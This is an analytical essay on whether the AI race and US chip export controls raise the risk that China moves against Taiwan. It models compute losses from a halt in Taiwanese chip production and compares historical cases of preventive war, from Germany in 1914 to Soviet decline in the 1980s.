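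China is far from replacing Taiwan's AI chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output need not fall for this to happen, because the percentage would also halve if Nvidia's output doubled and Huawei's stayed level. Chinese factories lack extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter export controls, but China's small share of the world's computing power is consistent with the analysis.

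### Two effects of export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. The rules also apply to foreign companies that use American technology, including TSMC. Washington has changed them repeatedly. In April 2025 it banned the sale to China of a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and it later relaxed some restrictions.

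Export controls slow China's access to compute, so they may widen the American lead and make Beijing more afraid of falling permanently behind. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls, together with action against distillation, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but that the opportunity may not last. A Chinese official who thought such a lead would be decisive could conclude that China also had limited time to act. The controls also mean that China would lose fewer Taiwanese chips if production stopped.

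A rough calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose the United States gets 90 units of new AI compute a year, while China gets 10 with export controls and 30 without them. Taiwan supplies 90 per cent of the American units now and 60 per cent once the United States has its own plants. The 60 per cent figure is close to what the Arizona plan implies. Taiwan supplies 80 per cent of China's units without controls, 50 per cent with them, and 10 per cent once China has its own plants. The shares for China are guesses. Now suppose production in Taiwan stops for a year.

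| Situation | US loss | Chinese loss | US-to-China ratio of new supply before the halt | Ratio during the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, neither has its own plants | 81 | 24 | 3 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Controls, neither has its own plants (closest to late 2026) | 81 | 5 | 9 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Controls, only China has its own plants | 81 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Controls, only the US has its own plants | 54 | 5 | 9 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 |
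| Controls, both have their own plants | 54 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

On these numbers, export controls cut China's loss from a halt in Taiwanese chip supply from 24 units to 5. They also increase China's relative gain, because a halt would reduce the American advantage to a fifth of its size instead of a half. A halt would be most tempting if China replaced Taiwanese chips before the United States did. China therefore has a reason to act before chip production in Arizona grows further, but also a reason to wait until its own factories are ready.

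Existing data centres would keep running if new supply halted. If the United States started with 90 units and China with 10, each equal to a year's supply, a year-long halt under late-2026 conditions would leave them with 99 and 15. After three years they would have 117 and 25, a ratio of nearly five to one. If China's own factories doubled their output every year, the ratio after three years would be 2.6 to 1.

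American research would slow substantially, however. Parrack's rough rule for how compute affects research speed implies that American laboratories would work at about 74 per cent of the speed they would otherwise have reached after one year, and at 57 per cent after three.

The calculation includes only AI compute, so it understates what China would lose. The controls cover the most advanced chips, but Chinese manufacturers still buy many ordinary Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and other goods. A war could also deprive China of much of its foreign trade.

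### Whether chips protect Taiwan or endanger it

Taiwan's chip industry has long been called a "silicon shield", on the theory that shared dependence restrains Beijing because an attack would damage China's economy as well as everyone else's and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) supports the claim about economic damage in its *Annual Threat Assessment*, warning that a long war over Taiwan would risk unprecedented costs to the American, Chinese and world economies.

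Export controls weaken the shield by reducing China's share of the loss, though only for advanced chips. New American plants reduce what Beijing could gain from a halt in Taiwan's chip supply, but they may also make Washington less willing to fight for the island. According to the Stimson Center, pressure to move production has already reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States and raised doubts about the shield. Some Americans already think the stakes are limited, including Kavanagh, who argues in a paper for Brookings (2026) that Taiwan's autonomy is not of existential importance to the United States.

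Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that Taiwan's chip industry, often described as a shield against invasion, could become a target. The American lead depends largely on chips from Taiwan, and China can no longer buy the best of them. If Chinese leaders decided that the United States was close to a breakthrough they could not match, stopping production would slow the United States and give China time to catch up. This benefit would shrink as TSMC's American plants matured, so Chinese leaders would have reason to act soon. Japan's response to the American oil embargo of 1941 is the usual precedent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames the export controls and American talk of decisive advantage for creating an avoidable danger to Taiwan.

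American hawks fear Chinese control of Taiwan for a similar reason. Benard argues in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) that the mere prospect of China disrupting the chip supply or granting access selectively would upset the balance of technological power, even if China could not run every plant well.

The argument that advanced chips make Taiwan a target depends on Beijing believing that an American lead in AI would be decisive, and the public evidence for that belief is weak. Beijing also has less risky ways to put pressure on the same supply chain, such as its restrictions on rare earth metals and magnets. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to remain Beijing's most important consideration. They add that China's economy is fragile and its army has little combat experience.

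In the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Hsiao argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing, which wanted the island long before large language models existed and would want it even without the fabs. Her best evidence is that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using overseas foundries, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. Beijing would have little reason to consider this if it planned to seize TSMC for its chips.

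The proposed ban is good evidence against a plan to capture the fabs, but it is consistent with a plan to shut them down. A state that planned to stop Taiwanese production would want its own companies to find other suppliers first. So would a state that only expected Washington to keep tightening the controls, which is the simpler explanation.

AI could still matter if the decision about Taiwan were otherwise close. Suppose China's leaders value unification at 100, a failed invasion at −120, and the war itself at −20 whoever wins. An invasion with a 40 per cent chance of success is then worth −52 to them. The fighting would probably stop the fabs even if the invasion failed, so Beijing could expect to delay American AI in either case. That delay would have to be worth more than 52 to justify the war. If Beijing saw only a 10 per cent chance that the American lead would become decisive, and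 valued the delay only in that event, the delay would have to be worth more than 520, over five times the value of unification.

If a better-prepared army raised the chance of success to 60 per cent, the invasion would be worth −8 and the delay would need to be worth only 80. Fear of American AI is therefore most dangerous when China already thinks an invasion is nearly justified on other grounds.

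### What American officials expect

US intelligence agencies do not think that point has come. In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence assessed that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. Chinese officials recognise that an amphibious invasion would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. The factors that the assessment lists as ones Beijing would weigh include the readiness of China's armed forces, Taiwan's politics and the likelihood of American intervention, but not the AI race. It mentions chips only as something a conflict might disrupt.

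By October, American officials thought a Chinese invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Xi had told the armed forces to be ready by 2027, but his anti-corruption campaign had slowed their preparations and reduced a military commission that once had seven members to two active ones, including himself. Beijing also wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government. The officials expected the danger to rise if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, won a fourth consecutive term.

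Others think the intelligence agencies' March assessment is too relaxed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that some China experts considered its conclusion faulty. Before the assessment, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, points to civilian ferries that can launch amphibious armoured vehicles, equipment for landing forces without a port, and dozens of hardened air bases. These preparations show that China wants the option of invading, though it may not have decided to use it.

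China may be more likely to blockade Taiwan than to invade it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) warned in November that Beijing was developing the means to blockade or quarantine Taiwan without a full invasion, which could disrupt the world's chip supply, according to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. A year earlier, the commission relayed warnings from American and Taiwanese officers that a blockade could begin within "a matter of hours" (Taipei Times, 2025). Senator Tammy Duckworth thinks China might present a blockade as a maritime safety measure in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026).

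In 2026, officials pushed back their estimates of when China might invade Taiwan, citing elections and purges. If the AI race were driving Xi's timetable, he should have felt more urgency that year, as evidence of faster American progress accumulated.

### What a blockade or invasion would achieve

A blockade would put heavy pressure on Taiwan, whose exports equal about 70 per cent of its economic output, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026). Chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air, so blocking shipments by sea would not be enough to stop their export. China would also have to close the airspace or cut off the imported fuel and materials that the fabs need. China could lift the blockade in return for concessions, such as looser export controls. But a blockade would also give the United States time to respond and a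 strong reason to speed up work on its own plants.

An invasion would probably stop production for much longer, but it would bring China few chips. The fabs need EUV machines from the Dutch company ASML, along with spare parts, chemicals, software and thousands of skilled engineers. Governments that already restrict sales to China would be very unlikely to supply a Chinese occupier. War damage or sabotage could also make the fabs useless.

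Beijing could therefore expect that taking Taiwan would delay American AI but would not give China the American lead, because American companies would keep their models, methods and existing data centres. It might also lead to a long war with the United States. Success would strengthen China's position in the western Pacific, but it would probably push China's neighbours closer together and would not bring China close to global control.

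### Telling the two motives apart

If China moves against Taiwan, its reasons will affect what could end the crisis. Concessions on AI would do little to settle a dispute about sovereignty. If China acted because it feared superintelligence, political talks with Taipei would not calm its government.

| What to watch | More likely if the AI race is the motive | More likely if the older dispute is the motive |
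|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after a leap in American AI, or shortly before Arizona can package its own chips | After a Taiwanese election or a step towards formal independence, or once the army is ready |
| Demands | Access to chips, or limits on American AI | Talks on unification, or an end to American arms sales |
| First targets | Chip exports and the fabs' power supply | Taiwan's leaders, its armed forces and possible landing sites |
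| Preparations | Stockpiling AI chips and pooling the country's compute | Gathering ferries, troops and landing equipment |
| Terms for stopping | A deal on AI with no progress on unification | Progress on unification, with chip exports resuming |

The timing of any Chinese move against Taiwan will be hard to interpret in the next two years. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that a Communist Party congress in late 2027 and elections in both Taiwan and the United States in 2028 fall in the period when many forecasters expect AGI. If China blockaded Taiwan after a Democratic Progressive Party victory, it could be responding to the election or trying to act before a democratic lead in AI became decisive.

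Demands and terms for stopping are better evidence of motive, because a government has to ask for what it wants if it hopes to get it. In 2026 Beijing was pressing Washington to end arms sales to Taiwan, a demand that is part of the older dispute over the island. An ultimatum that TSMC stop supplying American AI companies, with no mention of unification, would be the clearest sign that the AI race had become the motive.

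## Checking the argument against history

Fear of decline usually comes mixed with older quarrels, so historians have trouble isolating it as a cause of past wars, as an observer would with a Chinese move against Taiwan. Levy, in *Preventive War*, cannot think of any war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause. Leaders who attack also tend to claim that they had run out of time, so collecting such claims would prove little. A better test is to examine what states did when they saw their position getting worse, including states that chose not to attack. Of the five main cases here, three ended in war and two did not.

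### What theories of decline predict

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that major wars usually begin with the state that has the strongest armed forces, when it expects a deep and unavoidable decline. A state is most dangerous when it is ahead in weapons but behind in economic output, population and raw materials, because it can't expect to recover later. If there are several great powers, Copeland expects only a state with a clear military advantage to attack. If there are just two, a state that is equal to its rival or somewhat weaker might also attack.

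Levy explains that the number of powers matters because a declining state with several powers around it can look for allies instead of fighting. It also has to worry that a preventive war will weaken it and leave it exposed to the powers that stayed out.

Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) also treats closing windows as a cause of war, but distinguishes real windows from imagined ones. Van Evera thinks leaders often exaggerate both how far their states will decline and how much an attack would help. Closing windows also cut diplomacy short, since a declining state loses strength while talks go on.

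According to Copeland's account, a China that trails in both AI and military power is not a typical attacker, but it is closer to one if there are only two major powers in AI.

### Germany in 1914

After losing a war to Japan in 1905, Russia rebuilt its army and extended the railways that would carry it towards Germany. Russia expected to finish in 1917. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise, so faster Russian mobilisation would ruin the plan. According to Levy, German generals were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they could not beat Russia and France together.

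Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told Kaiser Wilhelm II at a meeting in December 1912 that war was inevitable and "the sooner, the better", according to the record in German History in Documents and Images' *The War Council*. Admiral Tirpitz said the navy would prefer to wait a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany had less money for weapons than its opponents. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe a surge of German newspaper articles warning that Russia would start a war in 1917 unless Germany attacked first.

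Germany had alternatives to war. It spent only 3.5 per cent of its national income on defence, and the historian Niall Ferguson argues that it could have spent more if its political system had let the government raise the money. It could also have restrained its ally Austria-Hungary after an assassin killed the Austrian heir in June 1914. Instead, the Kaiser, the army's leaders and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, encouraged Austria to attack Serbia quickly, believing that Russia would probably stay out. When Russia mobilised, Germany went to war with Russia and France.

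Bethmann knew that a world war could destroy the regime. In June 1914 he had remarked that such a war would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and might topple some thrones, as happened to the Kaiser's in 1918.

Historians disagree about how far fear of Russia drove the decision. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that Germany had decided on war by December 1912 and used the assassination as its opportunity. Nearly all historians have dropped the claim about 1912, and Fischer later denied having made it. Marc Trachtenberg, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker continued the wider debate in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017).

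Trachtenberg accepts that preventive thinking shaped German policy. Bethmann later called the war preventive "in a certain sense". But Trachtenberg finds similar thinking among Germany's enemies. General Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote in late July 1914 that France would never find a better strategic opportunity. The Russian war minister had argued in 1912 that war was unavoidable and that Russia would profit from starting it soon.

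Copeland replies that France and Russia would have preferred peace and mobilised only because they expected war within days. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one because this might be its last good chance. Schuker agrees that Germany was different but doubts that its fear of a rearmed Russia had much basis, because its leaders had no intelligence indicating that Russia would turn hostile.

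Others reject the preventive explanation. Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte argue that Bethmann was not thinking in terms of preventive war. Otte holds that he wanted to keep the conflict local. Keir Lieber argues in *The New History of World War I* that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent and knew that it would probably be long and bloody.

The evidence for a preventive motive is good, because it comes from men who took part in the decision. It is much less clear that the motive was enough to cause the war. Germany passed up a better opportunity in 1905, when Russia had just lost to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, called for a preventive war that year, and 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* suggests this probably cost him his job. Moltke's uncle had made similar requests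 in 1875 and 1887, but Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor at the time, who compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", refused them.

Other powers held back too. Mulligan (2014), in *Restraints on preventive war before 1914*, examines four occasions between 1871 and 1913 when great powers considered preventive war, and finds that their leaders rejected it every time. Germany also made a limited war harder to fight in 1913, when Moltke cancelled the plan to send most of the army east. After that, a war against Russia had to begin with an attack on France.

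### Germany in the late 1930s

On 5 November 1937 Hitler spent about four hours explaining his plans to his foreign minister, his war minister and the heads of the armed services. His adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, wrote up the meeting five days later. *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services*, the English text in German History in Documents and Images, contains an unusually direct statement by a dictator that his position would weaken with time.

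Hitler said that Germany's situation could only get worse after 1943–45. Germany had begun to rearm early, but by then other countries would have caught up, German equipment would be going out of date, and its secret weapons might no longer be secret. Germany could also run short of foreign currency to import food, which he thought would mark the start of the regime's decline. He saw the ageing of the Nazi movement and its leaders as another reason to hurry. He was determined to act by 1943–45 at the latest, and possibly in 1938 if civil strife or a war with Italy kept France busy.

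Hitler had largely created this window himself. As he told the meeting, other countries were strengthening their defences every year because they expected Germany to attack. His aim of taking land in Europe for German settlement also came before his fear of decline, and he had already dismissed self-sufficiency and greater trade as alternatives. That fear helps explain when he went to war, but a German government satisfied with its borders would have had no such deadline.

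Nazi Germany is the case closest to a bid for world domination, though historians dispute how close. At the meeting, Hitler spoke of solving Germany's problem for one to three generations and left anything further to later generations. The historian Andreas Hillgruber believed that Hitler planned to start with Europe and eventually fight the United States for world power. Others think his serious aims stopped at Europe. Under both interpretations, Hitler's ambitions came from his beliefs about race and land, so neither supports the idea that a frightened government seeks global control because nothing less would make it safe.

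The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, and the army's commander, Werner von Fritsch, objected that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. They warned that a war with Italy would not stop France from also fighting Germany. Both men lost their posts within three months.

Historians also disagree about how much the meeting mattered. Wright and Stafford, in *A Blueprint for World War?*, point out that the commanders had wanted the meeting because a steel shortage was holding up rearmament. According to History Learning's *The Hossbach Memorandum*, A. J. P. Taylor considered the document misleading, while Timothy Mason thought Hitler might have been testing his advisers' opinions or responding to economic trouble.

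Hitler's later decisions add to the document's evidence that fear of decline influenced him. He attacked Poland in September 1939, long before his deadline. Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that he did so partly because British, French and American rearmament was about to overtake Germany's. Richard Overy, who doubts that the German economy was in crisis, thinks Hitler expected a local war with Poland.

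Britain and France had also faced a rival that would soon be harder to defeat. In March 1936, while the German army was still weak, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany that treaties required it to keep demilitarised. Levy and Norrin Ripsman found that Britain expected Germany's gains in relative power to be temporary, which made waiting attractive. Levy also cites Scott Silverstone's argument that both governments feared even a successful preventive war would divide their own people and produce an unstable peace. They fought a much stronger Germany three years later, so restraint can also be a mistake.

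### Japan in 1941

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and depended for fuel on the United States, its most likely enemy. The United States supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and the United States cut off the oil.

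Alexander's *The Descent to Pearl Harbor* recounts that an army study earlier in 1941 had concluded that Japan had enough oil and munitions for two years. In October the navy chief, Osami Nagano, complained that his ships were burning 400 tons of oil an hour. His planners also expected their fleet's tonnage to fall from about 70 per cent of the American fleet's in late 1941 to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, because the United States had started an enormous shipbuilding programme.

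Japan's leaders considered giving in, but Washington wanted them to withdraw from China, where they had fought for four years. They also tried bargaining, and in November offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil and other concessions. Waiting would have left the fleet without fuel. The remaining choice was to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and fight the United States at the same time.

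On 17 April, more than three months before the embargo, military planners had already agreed that Japan should fight if the Western powers cut off its supplies. Alexander criticises the army for measuring Japan's own strength without a proper comparison. Its planners concluded that if war could not be avoided, "we will manage by one means or another".

Japan sought regional dominance and a favourable settlement, not the conquest of the United States. It planned to take the resources of Southeast Asia, fortify a ring of Pacific islands and hold out until the Americans grew tired and negotiated, ideally after Germany had won in Europe.

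Copeland regards Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as a desperate preventive war, launched because Japan expected economic and military decline after restrictive trade policies had cut it off from resources. Other accounts stress Japan's own expansion, because Washington imposed the embargo only after Japan moved into southern Indochina. The two explanations are compatible, since Japan's conquests provoked the embargo, which then gave Japan a reason to attack before its supplies ran out.

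Of the three wars, Japan's war with the United States is the most relevant to a trailing autocracy. Levy observes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose advantage is growing, and calls Japan an important exception. He suggests that psychology may be part of the reason, since people take greater risks to avoid losing what they have than to gain something new. President Roosevelt wanted to put off war with Japan for as long as possible, but the oil embargo left Japan with much less reason to wait. A cut in chip supplies would be less urgent, because existing data centres would keep running without new chips, whereas Japan's fleet could not run without oil.

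Japan's leaders in 1941 also had an encouraging precedent. In 1904 Russia was finishing the Trans-Siberian Railway, enlarging its Pacific fleet and fortifying Port Arthur in Manchuria. Japan attacked before this work was complete, won, and gained control of Korea. But in that war it had fought for limited aims against an enemy that could use only part of its strength. The United States had a far larger economy than Japan and, after Pearl Harbor, no interest in a negotiated peace.

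### The United States from 1945 to 1949

After the Second World War, a democracy, the United States, had a limited time to act before its rival caught up. It alone had nuclear weapons, and it expected the Soviet Union to build them too. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any untrustworthy power's ability to make atomic bombs before that power had made much progress. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening Moscow with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

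Washington tried to reach an agreement without such a threat. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed atomic energy under an international authority, but Moscow refused it. The Truman administration then turned to containment, which meant economic aid to Western Europe, a larger nuclear arsenal and, in 1949, the NATO alliance.

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, gives the moral explanation for this restraint. It concludes that preventive war "never got a serious hearing" and that the most important reason was probably a strong American aversion to starting wars. Truman said publicly in 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

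There were also military reasons. The United States had only 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that even if the planned atomic attack succeeded completely, it would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 per cent. The Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe. So the American monopoly on atomic weapons did not amount to a decisive strategic advantage, at least in those years.

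Trachtenberg thinks officials took preventive war more seriously later, between 1949 and 1954. *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) traces how American planners worried about their shrinking nuclear lead in those years, and finds that many were drawn to the idea of forcing a confrontation while they were still ahead. The Eisenhower administration formally rejected preventive war in 1954. Moral aversion may therefore have mattered less than it seemed to, and fear of the consequences more.

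American intelligence also misjudged how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. It considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A leadership that waits for better evidence may therefore act too late.

The United States also passed up a chance to attack in the 1960s, when China was building its first bomb. American officials studied attacks on Chinese nuclear sites and asked whether Moscow might cooperate. Moscow showed no interest, President Johnson decided against acting alone, and China tested a weapon in October 1964. Burdette and Demelash expect a state with a monopoly on AGI to be especially tempted to protect it by force, but the only comparable monopoly, in nuclear weapons, ended without an attack.

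### The Soviet Union in the 1980s

The closest parallel to this argument is the Soviet Union, an autocracy that knew it had fallen behind a group of democracies in technology. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff from 1977 to 1984, warned that computers, sensors and precise long-range missiles were transforming war. He thought such weapons could soon do much of what only nuclear weapons could do before. He told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that the Soviet Union could not catch up without an economic revolution, which might require a political one.

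In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for stopping nuclear missiles in flight. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov accused him of trying to disarm the Soviet Union. If the shield worked, the United States could attack first and then stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. People now have the same fear about AI, that it could leave a country unable to launch a second strike.

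Soviet intelligence had already been looking for signs of an attack since 1981, when Andropov, then head of the KGB, launched Operation RYAN, named from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad had to report things like lights burning late in government offices and unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them.

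According to a 1990 American intelligence review, the KGB tried to measure the country's decline with a computer model that scored Soviet power against a fixed American value of 100. Soviet experts wanted a score of at least 60 for safety. By 1984 it had dropped to 45, which gave the Soviet government an unusually explicit warning that its time to act was running out.

It is uncertain how near this came to war. The 1990 review concluded that Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not seriously expect an attack and that later writers have exaggerated the danger. In either case, the risk was mainly of a preemptive war, and there is little sign that Soviet leaders considered a preventive one.

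Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, chose arms control and reform. At first he refused deep nuclear cuts unless the United States confined SDI to the laboratory. Soviet scientists told him that extra warheads and decoys would defeat a missile shield for much less than it cost to build. In 1987 he dropped the condition for medium-range missiles and signed a treaty eliminating them. A year later he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 people.

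Scholars explain this choice in different ways:

- Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth emphasise economic decline. Growth had slowed, defence took perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of national income, and the Soviet Union had little access to the international networks of companies that produced new technology. Cutting commitments was the obvious response.
- Archie Brown and Robert English emphasise people and ideas. Other members of the leadership would have tried to hold on, whereas Gorbachev and his advisers had come to see the West as less of a threat.
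- Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry emphasise security. Nuclear weapons protected the Soviet Union from invasion, and the Western democracies did not look likely to attempt one, so Moscow could retreat safely.
- Admirers of Reagan emphasise pressure, arguing that his military build-up convinced Moscow that it could not win the competition.

Gorbachev's ideas help to explain why the Soviet Union gave up so much, but not why it didn't attack between 1981 and 1985, under leaders who were much more hostile to the West. Nuclear weapons can explain that restraint, because a preventive war would have destroyed the country and a large arsenal made waiting bearable even with a KGB score of 45.

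The Soviet precedent is less reassuring for the regime than for the rest of the world. In 1991 the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the country broke apart without a foreign invasion. China's leaders have studied that collapse closely. In a speech in December 2012, soon after becoming party leader, Xi Jinping complained that nobody in the Soviet party had been man enough to resist. A Chinese leader may conclude from this that political reform is more dangerous than falling behind, though it doesn't follow that he would choose war.

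| Case | Expected loss | What the government did | Aim | Fate of the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Military balance, by 1917 | Went to war | To escape encirclement or dominate Europe (disputed) | Fell in 1918 |
| Germany, 1937–39 | Lead in rearmament, by 1943–45 | Went to war | Land in Europe, perhaps more later | Fell in 1945 |
| Japan, 1941 | Fuel within two years, naval balance by 1944 | Went to war | A regional empire and a negotiated peace | Surrendered in 1945 |
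| United States, 1945–49 | Nuclear monopoly | Built alliances and more weapons | Containment | Survived |
| Soviet Union, 1980s | Technological and military parity | Chose arms control and reform | Relief from the arms race | Fell in 1991 |

### How often states act

Individual cases can't show how common this behaviour is. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classed only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Reiter suggests that states refrain from preemption partly because striking first would harm them politically. His count is reassuring about scares such as Able Archer, but it doesn't show how many wars were caused by long-term decline.

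Preventive wars seem to be more common. Dan Lindley's *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts both kinds among 79 major wars since Napoleon's time. The best estimate is 29 per cent, or about 23 wars, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on how one classifies doubtful cases. The share was 15 to 18 per cent between 1815 and 1900, and 30 to 39 per cent after 1945.

The 29 per cent figure is the share of the wars Lindley studied that were preemptive or preventive, not the chance that a closing window leads to war. Calculating that chance would also require counting the windows that closed peacefully, and there is no agreed list of windows. If those 23 wars came from 100 closing windows, the chance of war was 23 per cent, but if they came from 1,000, it was about 2 per cent.

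Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) begins with the declining states instead. It identifies 18 occasions since 1870 on which a great power fell in the economic ranking. In 11 to 15 of them, the declining state reduced its commitments. War was an unusual response, but many of these declines were slower and milder than the one writers on AI have in mind.

Richard Ned Lebow wrote *Windows of opportunity* (1984) when many American strategists feared that Moscow would exploit a temporary advantage in land-based missiles. He used historical cases rather than statistics to examine whether states exploit such advantages. Germany's restraint in 1905 and America's during its years of nuclear superiority suggested that states usually don't, unless they already have a political reason for war. This fits Hitler's Germany well, since Hitler had a political reason for war before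 he had a deadline for starting one.

Statistical tests of preventive war have to account for expectations, because if a state attacks and stops its rival's rise, the power shift it feared never appears in the data. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson built a statistical model to predict states' future power, then used the predictions to estimate each state's chance of winning a future war against a given opponent. When a state's expected chance of winning rose, its opponent became more likely to start a war.

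This is good evidence that the motive exists, but not that it makes war likely. War between any two particular states in a given year is very rare. If an expected power shift doubled the yearly chance from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000, a researcher with enough data could detect the effect, but peace would still be overwhelmingly likely. The model's predictions may also differ from what leaders believed.

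*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) avoided some of these problems by using a laboratory game. In each of two stages, the rising side made an offer and the declining side chose whether to accept it or fight. The odds of winning a fight shifted towards the rising side between the stages. Smaller shifts produced fewer wars, as the bargaining model predicts, but the players had far less to lose than states do.

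*Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict and new nuclear programmes, argues that such conflict is more likely when the two sides start out very unequal and that, contrary to the usual view, the period when a rising state nears parity is not especially dangerous. On this account, the typical attacker is a strong state that strikes a weak rival before the rival becomes a serious threat, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In AI, this describes an American strike on a Chinese programme better than a Chinese strike on an American one.

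A large war may also begin without anyone choosing it. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Woosang Kim and James Morrow argue that shifts of power among great powers tend to cause small wars, some of which then spread. Governments would not have started these wars if they had known how large the wars would become. In July 1914, for example, Germany hoped that Russia would stay out. A blockade of Taiwan could spread into a larger war in the same way.

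### Powers that have peaked

In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), Michael Beckley argues that great powers are most aggressive after a long boom gives way to a lasting slowdown. By then they have strong armed forces and high ambitions, but they can no longer expect growth to deliver what they want. They tend to repress dissent at home and to seek markets, resources and influence abroad. His examples include imperial Germany and interwar Japan, but also the United States in the 1890s, which expanded in Latin America and the Pacific after a financial crisis. He and Hal Brands argued in *Danger Zone* (2022) that China had reached this point and would be most dangerous during the 2020s.

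If this is right, an expected American lead in AI would add to Beijing's existing fear of decline. But the behaviour Beckley describes is mostly expansion against weaker countries. In the 1890s, for example, the United States fought Spain, not the strongest power of the time. His theory therefore gives more reason to worry about pressure on Taiwan or the Philippines than about an attack on the United States.

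Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, replied in *The Delusion of Peak China* (2024) that Xi does not believe China has peaked. Medeiros argues that Chinese leaders think they are in a difficult period of a continuing rise. The dispute is partly about economics, but whether China has a motive to act preventively depends more on what Xi believes than on growth figures.

Germany complicates Beckley's argument because its economy was still growing strongly in 1914. Its leaders feared the Russian army. Levy suggests that some kinds of decline may frighten leaders more than others, and contrasts Germany's fear with Japan's worry about resources in 1941. No one has established how much a rival's lead in software would frighten leaders compared with a rival's larger army or a shortage of oil.

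### How far the record applies to nuclear powers

All three wars described above began before nuclear weapons existed, and both peaceful cases came afterwards. That pattern is encouraging, but it comes from a few cases that scholars picked because they are famous or well documented. Including the windows of 1875, 1887 and 1905, which passed without war, shows that restraint was common even without nuclear weapons.

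No nuclear power has fought a preventive war against another. The closest case may have been in 1969, when the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack China's young nuclear forces but did not. That episode, the American nuclear monopoly, China's first bomb and Soviet decline make four important windows for preventive war that closed peacefully. Four is a small sample, and even if each had carried a 30 per cent chance of war, there would have been about a one-in-four chance that all of them ended peacefully.

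The four cases also differ in relevance. In three of them, the possible target had few or no nuclear weapons, so attacking it was less dangerous than a Chinese attack on the United States would be. Only the Soviet Union in the 1980s was a nuclear power falling behind a stronger nuclear power. It had more reason than the others not to attack, but one case isn't enough to establish a rule.

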